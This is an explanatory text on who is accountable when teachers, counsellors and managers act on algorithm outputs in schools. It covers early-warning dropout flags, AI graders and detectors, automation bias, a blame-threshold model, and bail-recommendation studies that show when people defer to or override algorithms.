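# Assigning accountability for algorithm-informed decisions in education

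## Algorithm-informed decisions in education and what accountability means

An algorithm-informed decision is one that a person formally makes after seeing an algorithm's output. An algorithm here is a set of rules that a computer applies to data to produce a score, a label or a suggestion. Schools and universities use these outputs when they decide which students need help, what mark an essay deserves, whether the student wrote it, and whether someone at the gate is carrying a gun. The teacher, counsellor or other staff member can accept the output or decide differently, and the decision counts as theirs either way.

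When the decision turns out badly, though, several people have contributed to it. An AI-enabled camera system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a bag of chips as a firearm. This was one of the incidents that prompted *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on how schools buy such tools. Some people built the system, others chose it for the school, and somebody had to decide what to do about the alert. Working out who should answer for the error, and to whom, requires some vocabulary and a fairly exact understanding of how an output leads to action.

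### How common these systems are

The most detailed recent figures come from American schools. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 in the summer of 2025 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit. Of these teachers, 61% said that their school used student data to predict such things as whether individual students would drop out or were ready for college, and 20% said that their school or district analysed student data to predict which students might commit a crime or an act of violence. The survey also found that 89% of the teachers worked at schools that used software to monitor what students do online, and 36% at schools that used weapons-detection systems. Gaines (2025) reported for the broadcaster NPR that, in the same organisation's polling, more than 40% of teachers had used an AI detector,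 a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

These percentages are approximate because teachers do not always know which systems their district office uses. Not all of these systems use AI in the modern sense. For example, a simple formula that adds up absences and failing grades also predicts who will drop out.

Evidence on universities is more limited. In a survey by EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, 22% of respondents said their institution used AI tools to analyse student success, and 21% said it used them for learning analytics, the study of data on how students learn. The American Council on Education's *AI in Higher Education* reports that a quarter of institutions have adopted generative AI for student support, a broad category that may have little to do with decisions about individual students.

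Growth in educators' use of AI may have slowed. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026), published in the trade newspaper Education Week, reports survey results showing that use held steady over the past year. Rules have lagged behind use. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for the figure in its title and for the finding that half of schools have no AI policy. Some educators did not choose the technology. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 24% of teachers said that AI had automatically appeared in an education tool they already used.

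### From a student's record to a decision

One illustrative example is an early-warning system, software that estimates which students are likely to drop out. All the numbers used with it are also illustrative.

A student misses nine days in October. Teachers enter the absences in a register, and overnight, software combines them with other records. College systems of this kind draw on attendance patterns, falling activity in the learning management system (the website where students find and submit coursework) and grade trends, according to Insight Into Academia's *From Early Alerts to Enrollment Strategy*. The software turns the records into a risk score, which exceeds a cut-off, so a flag appears next to the student's name on a counsellor's screen. The counsellor may call the student in, refer the family to an attendance officer, or do nothing. As a result, the student may get a tutor,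 an unwelcome note on file, or no help during the weeks when it would have mattered.

The system designer is whoever builds and configures the software, either in-house or at a supplier (an outside company that sells or licenses it). Designers decide which records feed the score and what counts as dropping out. That definition is not obvious, because a student who moves away without paperwork can look the same in the data as one who quits. Designers usually set the cut-off too. They can measure how often the system erred on past students, but they have never met the student being scored and may not know how many counsellors the school employs.

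The manager, whether a principal, a dean, a district official or a governing body, chooses the system and sets the rules for its use. Managers control who sees the flags, how fast staff must respond and how much time and training staff get. Managers know the caseloads and hear the complaints, but their knowledge of the system's errors depends on what the supplier discloses, unless they compare last year's flags with what happened to the students.

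The educator is the teacher, lecturer, tutor or counsellor who deals with the student and acts on the output. Educators control the conversation with the student and, within the manager's rules, decide whether to have it. They may know that the nine days of absence were for a funeral abroad. They seldom know how the software weighs absences against grades or how often it is wrong. Only 14% of the teachers whom Laird and colleagues surveyed said that training or information on AI had covered what to do when a tool seems to produce incorrect or biased results.

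One person can hold two of these roles. Gaines reported on a student named Ostovitz in Prince George's County, Maryland, whom a teacher suspected of using AI. The teacher had run a detector on their own initiative. The district did not pay for the software, and its staff training advised against relying on such tools. After a meeting, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI, according to someone who attended. The teacher had made both the manager's choice of which tool to use and the educator's choice to act on the result.

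### What an educator can learn from a flag

Suppose the early-warning system covers 2,000 students, of whom 200 will drop out if nobody intervenes. The system flags 140 of those 200, along with 270 of the 1,800 who would have stayed anyway.

| | Will drop out | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 270 | 410 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 1,530 | 1,590 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

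A counsellor meeting a flagged student can put the risk of that student leaving at about 34%, because 140 of the 410 flagged students will leave. Without the flag, the counsellor could only have assumed the school's average of 10%. The flag more than triples the estimated risk, but roughly two in three flagged students will stay. The absence of a flag is also informative, since only 60 of the 1,590 unflagged students, just under 4%, will leave. Those 60 are still almost a third of all the students the school will lose.

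A supplier could describe the same system more flatteringly by saying that it flags 70% of future dropouts and classifies 1,670 of 2,000 students correctly, an accuracy of 83.5%. Both figures are true, but the accuracy figure is close to worthless because a system that flagged nobody would classify 1,800 students correctly, or 90%.

The 34% figure is also specific to this school, because the share of flags that are right depends on how many students drop out. At a school where only 100 of 2,000 students will drop out, the same software, if it still catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, would produce 70 correct flags and 285 false ones, so about 20% would be right. Where 600 of 2,000 will drop out, the same error rates would give 420 correct flags and 210 false ones, so two thirds would be right. A manager who accepts a figure from the supplier's other customers may therefore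 badly misjudge how often a flag is right at their own school.

Four counsellors would have about a hundred flagged students each. A manager who finds that unworkable can ask for a higher cut-off, which shortens the list but leaves more of the 200 unnoticed. Whoever sets the cut-off makes a value judgment, knowingly or not, about how many unnecessary meetings are acceptable to avoid missing one student.

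A flag also doesn't show why a student might leave or whether anything the school can offer would help. Education Week (2024) described a study by Harvard University's Center for Education Policy Research of the early-warning system in one large, unnamed district. Attendance improved, but not among low-income students, and only after students had become chronically absent. Identifying the students was evidently easier than helping them. When a counsellor does help a flagged student who then stays, the data look the same as if the flag had been false. Anyone who judges the counsellor or the software from dropout figures alone must take this into account.

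### From no algorithm to full automation

Schools rely on algorithms to very different degrees. Some decisions involve no algorithm, as when a tutor notices that a student has been absent three weeks in a row and phones them. In other cases, an algorithm provides only a prediction, which is an estimate of what is or will be the case, such as a dropout risk score or an AI detector's result for an essay. A prediction does not specify what to do, whereas a recommendation names an action. An early-warning system provides both if it displays "refer this student to the attendance officer" beside the risk score. The educator must then either follow the recommendation or override it by doing something else.

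In the most automated decisions, the algorithm's output takes effect without anyone weighing the individual case. Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic decisions in education governance*, gives the example of the International Baccalaureate, a diploma that universities in many countries accept for admission. Its governing organisation cancelled the spring 2020 exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to generate grades for 170,000 students in nearly 150 countries, based on historical and current-cohort data. Many students received lower grades than their teachers had expected, and some lost scholarships. They could use the standard appeals process or sit exams in November, both for a fee. The organisation did not disclose exactly how the algorithm worked, so students had little basis for challenging their grades.

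Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes fully automated decisions from mixed ones, in which a person decides with the help of an algorithm's output. Mixed decisions are more common in the public sector and are the subject here.

Where a system falls on this range depends on the manager's rules as much as on the software. If a principal orders counsellors to refer every flagged student, a bare prediction works as a strict recommendation. If the software emails parents as soon as a score crosses the cut-off, the same prediction has become an automated decision. Houston's school district rated teachers with proprietary software that analysed their students' test results. Wang recounts how the teachers' union sued, arguing that opaque ratings led to unfair evaluations and even dismissals. The district settled and agreed to stop using the system. Wang concludes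 that such algorithmic decisions are in effect policy decisions, made by companies over which the public has little oversight. That conclusion fits Houston's formula well, but less so systems where a counsellor really does weigh each flag. How often counsellors do this is an empirical question.

### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship with two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain their conduct to the forum and justify it. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. Scholars of public administration have widely adopted this definition. It is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable", which is often just praise for an organisation that behaves decently, and one can check against the facts whether it applies.

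The actor can be a person, such as a counsellor, or an organisation, such as a school district. The forum is the person or body that receives the account, such as a principal, an appeal panel or a court. The obligation may be formal or informal, but an actor who is free to say nothing is not accountable. The explanation must concern the actor's own conduct, and the forum must be able to question it. Consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is merely providing information. They can be as mild as public embarrassment, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman without power to punish reports to a parliament that has it.

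Several familiar arrangements fail this test. A district that publishes its early-warning system's error rates is being transparent, which helps, but nobody has had to justify anything yet. A principal who orders staff to act on every flag is exercising control. A school that asks parents for their views before buying the software is consulting them. Accountability comes after the conduct, although people often behave differently when they expect to give an account.

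An educator or manager may face several forums at once. Bovens lists political forums such as elected bodies, courts, administrative forums such as inspectors and auditors, professional bodies, and social forums such as parents and interest groups. They apply different standards, so a court will ask whether the school followed the law, while a professional tribunal will ask whether the counsellor acted as a competent counsellor should. Social forums are the least certain of the five, because they often lack any power to judge or sanction. School inspectorates in Britain and the Netherlands publish their reports online, and Bovens found little evidence that many parents act on them, though local principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

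Four other ideas are easy to confuse with accountability, and an invented case can show how they differ. In January a technician installs an update exactly as the supplier instructed, and it cuts off the attendance data. The manager receives two emails about the missing data and ignores them. A student stops attending, which would normally have triggered a flag. No counsellor calls, and the student leaves in March.

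- **Causal responsibility** is a matter of what contributed to the outcome. The technician's update did, and so did the manager's silence.
- **Moral responsibility** depends also on what a person knew or should have known, and on what they could have done. The technician probably did nothing wrong. The manager probably did.
- **Legal liability** exists where the law attaches a penalty or a duty to compensate. It can fall on the district as an organisation, sometimes without any individual fault, or on nobody.
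- **Blame** is what people actually think and say about who is at fault. The parents may well blame the counsellor, the only person they have met, who never had a flag to act on.

Accountability can be separate from all four. The district's superintendent may have to explain the episode to the school board without having caused it or done anything wrong. If the board accepts the explanation, the superintendent has been fully accountable but is blameless. Conversely, a counsellor can be blamed heavily without ever getting a hearing to explain.

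### What algorithms do to each part of accountability

Busuioc applied the definition to public bodies that use AI and found trouble at each stage, from information through explanation to consequences.

Accountability first requires information about how a decision was made, which algorithms can make hard to get. Some models are so complex that even their designers cannot trace how an input led to a score. Others are simple enough to follow, but the supplier treats them as trade secrets. Busuioc's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The company has kept its source code private, and outsiders detected patterns in its errors only when journalists compared predictions with later records. Complexity may not make a model more accurate, either. COMPAS draws on 137 features, but researchers have matched its performance with models that use two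 or three, so Busuioc wants public bodies to prefer models that users can understand. An early-warning system can meet that standard with a points formula that a counsellor can check by hand. A more basic problem in schools is that parents may not know a system exists, and so cannot question it. Among those whom Laird and colleagues surveyed, 89% of teachers but only 50% of parents said that their school monitored students' online activity.

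When a person makes a decision using an algorithm's output, someone has to explain both how the system arrived at that output and what part it played in the person's choice. The first explanation includes value choices that designers have built in, sometimes without telling anyone. Fairness is the standard example. A school might want a flag to be equally likely to be correct for every group of students, and also want students who would have stayed to face the same risk of a false flag whatever their group. The arithmetic above shows that these aims conflict when dropout rates differ. With identical error rates, a flag is right 34% of the time in a group where 10% drop out and only 20% of the time in a group where 5% do. Unless prediction is near-perfect, the designer has to give up one of these aims, and no forum can ask for a justification if nobody outside the design team knows about the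 choice. The second explanation is difficult because people may not know how much an output influenced them. Psychologists have documented automation bias, a tendency to miss or discount evidence that an automated system is wrong.

Consequences depend on the two earlier stages. A student who cannot find out how a score was calculated can hardly contest it, and without complaints the school may never learn that the system is failing. Busuioc describes a Wisconsin case in which a judge cited a COMPAS score when sentencing a defendant to six years in prison. The supplier had not revealed its method to the court or the defendant, but the state's supreme court found no breach of due process. The 2020 diploma students were in a similar position, though with less at stake.

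In Busuioc's view, none of this frees the people involved from accountability. Managers should be accountable for buying tools that allow staff to give reasons, for having those tools independently checked before use and monitored afterwards, and for providing training. Individual decision-makers remain responsible for the outcomes of their decisions and must understand broadly how the system works and where it fails. Developers should test for bias as well as accuracy and build systems whose failures users can spot.

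This argument about who should be accountable contains a tension, because Busuioc also warns that a person with little insight into a system is a "hollow check" on it. If so, holding that person responsible for the outcome is fair only when the manager and the designer have done their part first. A counsellor who receives a hundred flags, but isn't told the error rate and has no time to investigate any of them, is formally responsible for every decision with very little means of making good ones.

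## Why people defer to an algorithm's recommendation

Deferring to an algorithm means following its recommendation either without weighing it or against one's own judgment. Heavy caseloads encourage deference. A counsellor with a hundred flagged students and no time to investigate them will probably follow the system's recommendations. But people with time to think defer as well. Some don't notice that a recommendation is wrong. Others suspect that it is wrong but follow it anyway, because they expect less trouble over a mistake if the system recommended it.

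To understand why staff follow bad recommendations, a manager has to distinguish people who overlook errors from people who see them and keep quiet. Publishing the system's error rate might help a counsellor who overlooks errors, but it would do little for one who keeps quiet about them.

### Missing the system's errors

The cognitive cause is automation bias, the tendency to overlook evidence that a system is wrong, which psychologists documented in aviation and medicine well before schools had AI tools. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect, describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a counsellor might refer a family to the attendance officer even though the register shows that the school excused the absences.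 In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In the illustrative school described earlier, the software does not flag 60 of the 200 students who will drop out. A counsellor who sees one of them withdraw from friends but takes the missing flag as reassurance makes this error. Schools can easily overlook errors of omission because nobody reviews a list of students without flags.

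In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial in a large undergraduate course, teaching assistants who received AI-suggested feedback on students' work described the risk of deferring to it. They said they judged the work themselves before consulting the suggestions, but one worried that if the AI called something good when it wasn't, "I might skip over something."

Complex tasks and time pressure may make over-reliance worse, according to the studies that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews. Both are common in schools.

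Deference can also be uneven. In selective adherence, people follow an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype they already hold and doubt it when it doesn't. Suppose that software wrongly flags 50 students in each of two neighbourhoods. A counsellor who expects trouble from the first neighbourhood checks only 10 of its flags, but checks 40 from the second. If every check reveals the error, the counsellor needlessly calls in 40 students from the first neighbourhood and 10 from the second. Overall, the counsellor followed half of the false flags, which might not look alarming. But the software made the same number of errors in both neighbourhoods, so the unfairness came from the counsellor's choice of which flags to check. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) have registered a related trial to test whether students' names affect the marks that teachers give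 for identical work, and whether AI support changes that.

People who expect to be held accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, according to *Computer Says No* (2021), an article on organisational responsibility. But the same expectation can make them afraid to depart from the algorithm's recommendation.

### A model of the incentive to follow

A simple model shows how that fear of blame affects an educator who must either follow a recommendation or override it. Let *p* be the chance, in the educator's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *f* be the blame the educator expects for wrongly following it, and *o* the blame for wrongly overriding it. A decision that turns out right brings no blame.

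If the educator follows the recommendation, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected blame is *p* × *f*. If the educator overrides it, the override is a mistake whenever the recommendation was right, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *o*. An educator who wants to minimise blame therefore overrides only if

(1 − *p*) × *o* < *p* × *f*, which rearranges to *p* > *o* / (*o* + *f*).

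When both mistakes attract equal blame, the threshold for overriding is 0.5, so the educator does whatever seems more likely to be right. When a wrong override attracts four times as much blame as wrongly following the recommendation, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. For example, if *f* is 1, *o* is 4, and the educator thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be wrong, the expected blame is 0.7 for following it and 1.2 for overriding it. The educator therefore follows the recommendation despite believing it is probably wrong.

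| Blame for a wrong override, relative to wrongly following | Educator overrides only if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Four times as much | 80% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |

The ratio of *o* to *f* depends partly on how often people discover each kind of mistake. If a counsellor ignores a flag and the student drops out, anyone can find the flag in the system afterwards, whereas following a false flag leads to an unnecessary meeting that few people will ever hear about. If observers judged both mistakes equally harshly but discovered 80% of wrong overrides and 20% of wrong decisions to follow, the ratio would be four to one.

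A person with automation bias doesn't check a recommendation and so underestimates *p*, while the incentive raises the threshold that *p* has to exceed. An educator can have both problems at once.

The model leaves out the educator's concern for the student, which is surely strong in most educators. It also treats blame as something that only other people impose, although people may punish themselves too. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a more general model, in which a recommendation changes what the decision-maker wants as well as what they believe. A doctor may order a test because missing a diagnosis feels worse after an algorithm has advised testing. In this model too, people follow recommendations more often as a result. In both models, the decision depends on the penalty the person expects, whether or not observers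 would really blame them less for following the recommendation.

### The Kentucky bail study

The most careful test of the incentive comes from courts. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies Kentucky, where judges had a risk prediction for each defendant before they had any recommendation about what to do with it.

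The prediction came from a checklist of twelve questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research. For instance, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer telephoned the judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

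A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

This sequence separates two explanations. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, it should have no effect on judges who already know the risk level. If it reduces the judge's loss from a mistake, judges should set money bail less often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. As an invented example, suppose that money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, at a loss to the judge of 1 unit, while release without it would lead to a missed court date or a new arrest 20% of the time, at a loss of 4 units. The expected loss is 0.5 for money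 bail and 0.8 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts the loss from a bad release to 2 units, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses release, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using a difference-in-differences comparison. The change in high-risk cases served as an estimate of how low- and moderate-risk cases would have changed without the recommendation. Decisions to set no money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

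The other method, differences-in-discontinuities, compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first got a lenient recommendation. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. These differences also existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

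These estimates could still be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by comparing decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The difference was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points to the recommendation itself, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for cases close to the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants with a risk score of zero and only a misdemeanour charge. Judges can see that these defendants are low-risk without a label, so this rise also suggests that the recommendation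 itself had an effect.

Albright interprets the results as showing that recommendations reduce judges' liability. If a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to the legislature that issued the recommendation. Departing from a recommendation may expose the decision-maker to more blame. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail had been out of line with the risk assessment. A school therapist described the worry about ignoring a high-risk warning: "and you're just going to let them go?"

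The liability explanation is plausible, but the court records contain only judges' decisions, so they can't confirm it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, seeing it as what the legislature had deliberately chosen. Others may have found it easier to agree than to justify departing from it. The study better supports the narrower claim that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

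Whoever sets the cut-off for a recommendation can shift decisions without changing the predictions. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so it set the checklist's cut-off at 14 points. About 90% of cases fell below that cut-off, while judges had been setting no money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing.

### Judges before elections

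If expected blame drives deference, people should defer more when under closer scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Their data covered 38,953 hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. Just before the election, those 17 judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. The rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested barely changed.

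The algorithm had not become more accurate during the campaign, so better information is an unlikely explanation. In the model's terms, the election raised *o*, because opponents can easily attack a judge who frees someone against the system's advice. But a judge who merely wanted to look tough on crime would also detain more high-risk defendants, so this study isolates the effect of a recommendation less well than the Kentucky study. It still suggests that more public attention can increase deference without improving decisions. A school criticized for missing a threat may put similar pressure on its staff.

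### Experiments with teachers

Two experiments from 2026 tested educators. One, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the mark came from an AI grader and the rest that it came from a colleague. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

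When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the extra error at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

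A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off, so teachers with either label corrected much of the error. They also left a good deal of it uncorrected, even with the right answers in front of them. Because this happened under both labels, most of the remaining error had little to do with AI. People may be reluctant to move far from any number already on the page. The AI label made the remaining error somewhat larger, but only when the error hurt the student.

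Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the system as competent and as responsible for its decisions. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because teachers were asked about these perceptions only after they had given their marks, and they rated human markers as more able than AI ones in both situations. Fear of blame is an unlikely explanation, since the marks had no consequences for the teachers or for a real student. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups were uncertain.

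The other experiment, reported in Yan's *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), concerned teaching decisions. The participants were 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a plan of action and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched the judgment of an expert panel, and the other half were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished tasks and took part in other ways. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed low engagement.

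Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation before answering reproduced both its plan and its reason 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for trainees who recorded their own answer first. Trainees who answered first were also more accurate on these items (53.5% against 37.3%), and those who saw the recommendation first did worse than a group without any AI. When the recommendations were good, the order made no significant difference, and both groups were right about two thirds of the time. Answering first therefore did not clearly keep trainees from benefiting from good advice, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

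The result fits automation bias, because a fluent explanation can determine which facts a reader notices. But Yan did not measure what trainees paid attention to, and real systems are unlikely to be wrong half the time. The trainees also chose among prepared answers on a website and did not have to teach a class the next day.

Teachers do not always defer to an algorithm's recommendation. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot in which teachers edited the AI's comments, clarified grades and questioned its scores more than its written feedback.

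The closest evidence on risk flags comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that call screeners were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the risk score it displayed was erroneous. The screeners had other information about the family, but a counsellor may not have such information about a student.

### When people ignore good advice

People also sometimes trust an algorithm too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, describes algorithm aversion as the tendency to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. A teacher who sees an AI marker make one absurd mistake may ignore it for the rest of term, even if the teacher's own marks contain more errors.

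Expertise seems to make people less likely to defer to an algorithm. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore ran eight experiments on forecasts and estimates, which *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises. Lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. But 70 national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than the 301 lay people did and heavily discounted advice of any kind. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

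Judges in the court studies also often went against the recommendation. Adding Albright's 15-point effect to the 31% base gives 46%, so Kentucky judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that full compliance would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points, but the share rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Release is a different measure from Albright's, since some defendants are released after paying bail, but both measures show a large gap between the recommendation and what judges did. The American Constitution Society also found that some judges released over 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without financial conditions, while others almost never did. In the elections study, judges released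 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, according to figures from Angelova and colleagues.

These findings refute the idea that people generally do what a computer tells them, but they are consistent with the model. A recommendation can raise the threshold for an override without stopping many people from overriding it, especially where judges fear a notorious release far more than an unnecessary night in jail.

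Deference and aversion can occur in the same people. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes a test in which doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They had no way to tell good advice from bad, so either more trust or more suspicion would have reduced one error and increased the other.

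### Warranted reliance

Following a recommendation is often right because the system is more accurate than the person. Suppose a system chooses correctly between two options in 90% of cases, an educator working alone does so in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 260 times, with the system right in 180 and the educator right in 80. An educator who always follows the system will therefore get 900 cases right instead of 800.

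The educator can still improve on the system's 900 correct decisions by overriding it selectively. If they override it 60 times, correcting 45 errors and introducing 15, the total rises to 930. To do that, they need to know something that isn't in the system's data, such as that a student's nine absences were for a funeral abroad. If the educator has only the attendance record that the software used, a second opinion adds little.

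Judges rarely manage such selective overriding, according to Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The researchers compared each judge's results in a large mid-Atlantic city with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same proportion of defendants, so that a judge did not look inaccurate merely for being lenient. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but because cases reached judges more or less at random, they could estimate it from the records of more lenient judges.

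Overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, but differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime.

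A court administrator could not have told these groups apart from their override rates alone. Asking every judge for more overrides would have made most of them less accurate, and forbidding overrides would have wasted the skill of the best judges. The aim should be warranted reliance, which means following a recommendation when there is good reason to think it will serve the student better than the alternative, and overriding it when there isn't. Whether reliance was warranted depends on what the educator could know at the time, since even a well-founded decision sometimes turns out badly.

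This is harder in education than in bail decisions, because schools often lack an agreed right answer. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) covers nearly 800 calculus students and notes that human markers disagree, especially on borderline or unconventional answers. A gap between the AI's mark and a teaching assistant's mark therefore doesn't show which was wrong. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers compared unlabelled marks for design assignments. More teachers preferred the teaching assistant's mark in six of the ten samples, and more preferred the AI's in the other four.

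Reliability also varies from one task to the next. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) compares AI marks for programming work with the totals teaching staff gave. The AI's marks differed from the staff's by an average of 4.3 points out of 100 on one lab test and 17.7 out of 115 on another, though each comparison involved only about 20 students. A lecturer who had checked the system on the first test would have had little basis for trusting it on the second. How much reliance is justified can also vary within a single exam. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that instructors accept the AI's mark when it gives full credit, and that human marking focus on partly correct or ambiguous answers.

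Whether an educator should follow a recommendation depends on more than its accuracy, because one mistake may hurt a student much more than the other. The threshold model can account for this if *f* and *o* stand for harm to the student instead of blame to the educator. Suppose that failing to help a student who is about to drop out is nine times as harmful as calling one in for an unnecessary chat. The threshold is then 0.9. In the illustrative school, a flag has a 66% chance of being wrong, so a counsellor who knows nothing else about a flagged student should still call them in. With an AI detector, the harms may be reversed. If a false accusation of cheating is nine times as harmful as letting an AI-written essay pass, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a teacher should not accuse the student if the chance that the detector is wrong exceeds 10%. But a teacher who expects four times as much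 blame for ignoring the detector as for wrongly trusting it has a threshold of 0.8. When the chance of error is between 10% and 80%, accusing the student minimizes the teacher's expected blame but not the expected harm to the student.

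## How organisations and officials use algorithms to avoid blame

Managers and officials worry about blame too, and they can do more to avoid it than a counsellor deciding whether to follow a flag. They choose the system, write the rules for its use and decide who announces the results. Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for conduct meant to reduce the blame a person receives, whether or not it improves the decision.

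### Why losses weigh more than gains

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. This is because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, pass difficult decisions to others, find scapegoats or switch to the popular side. They may also give up their discretion, even over decisions that could have earned them credit.

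An official can lose less support by letting a formula make a decision, even though this also means getting less credit. Suppose a principal has 40 tutoring places and 60 families who want one, and the principal loses three times as much support from each disappointed family as they gain from each pleased one. If the principal chooses the students personally, the net change in support is 40 − 60, or −20. If a formula chooses them, and families give the principal only half as much credit or blame, the net change is 20 − 30, or −10, so the principal does better with the formula. If losses and gains weighed the same, choosing personally would bring +20 and the formula only +10, so the principal would keep the decision.

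Weaver wrote about politicians, but people who work under them have similar reasons to be cautious. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. A superintendent who reports to an elected school board may therefore expect more attention for a bad year than for a good one.

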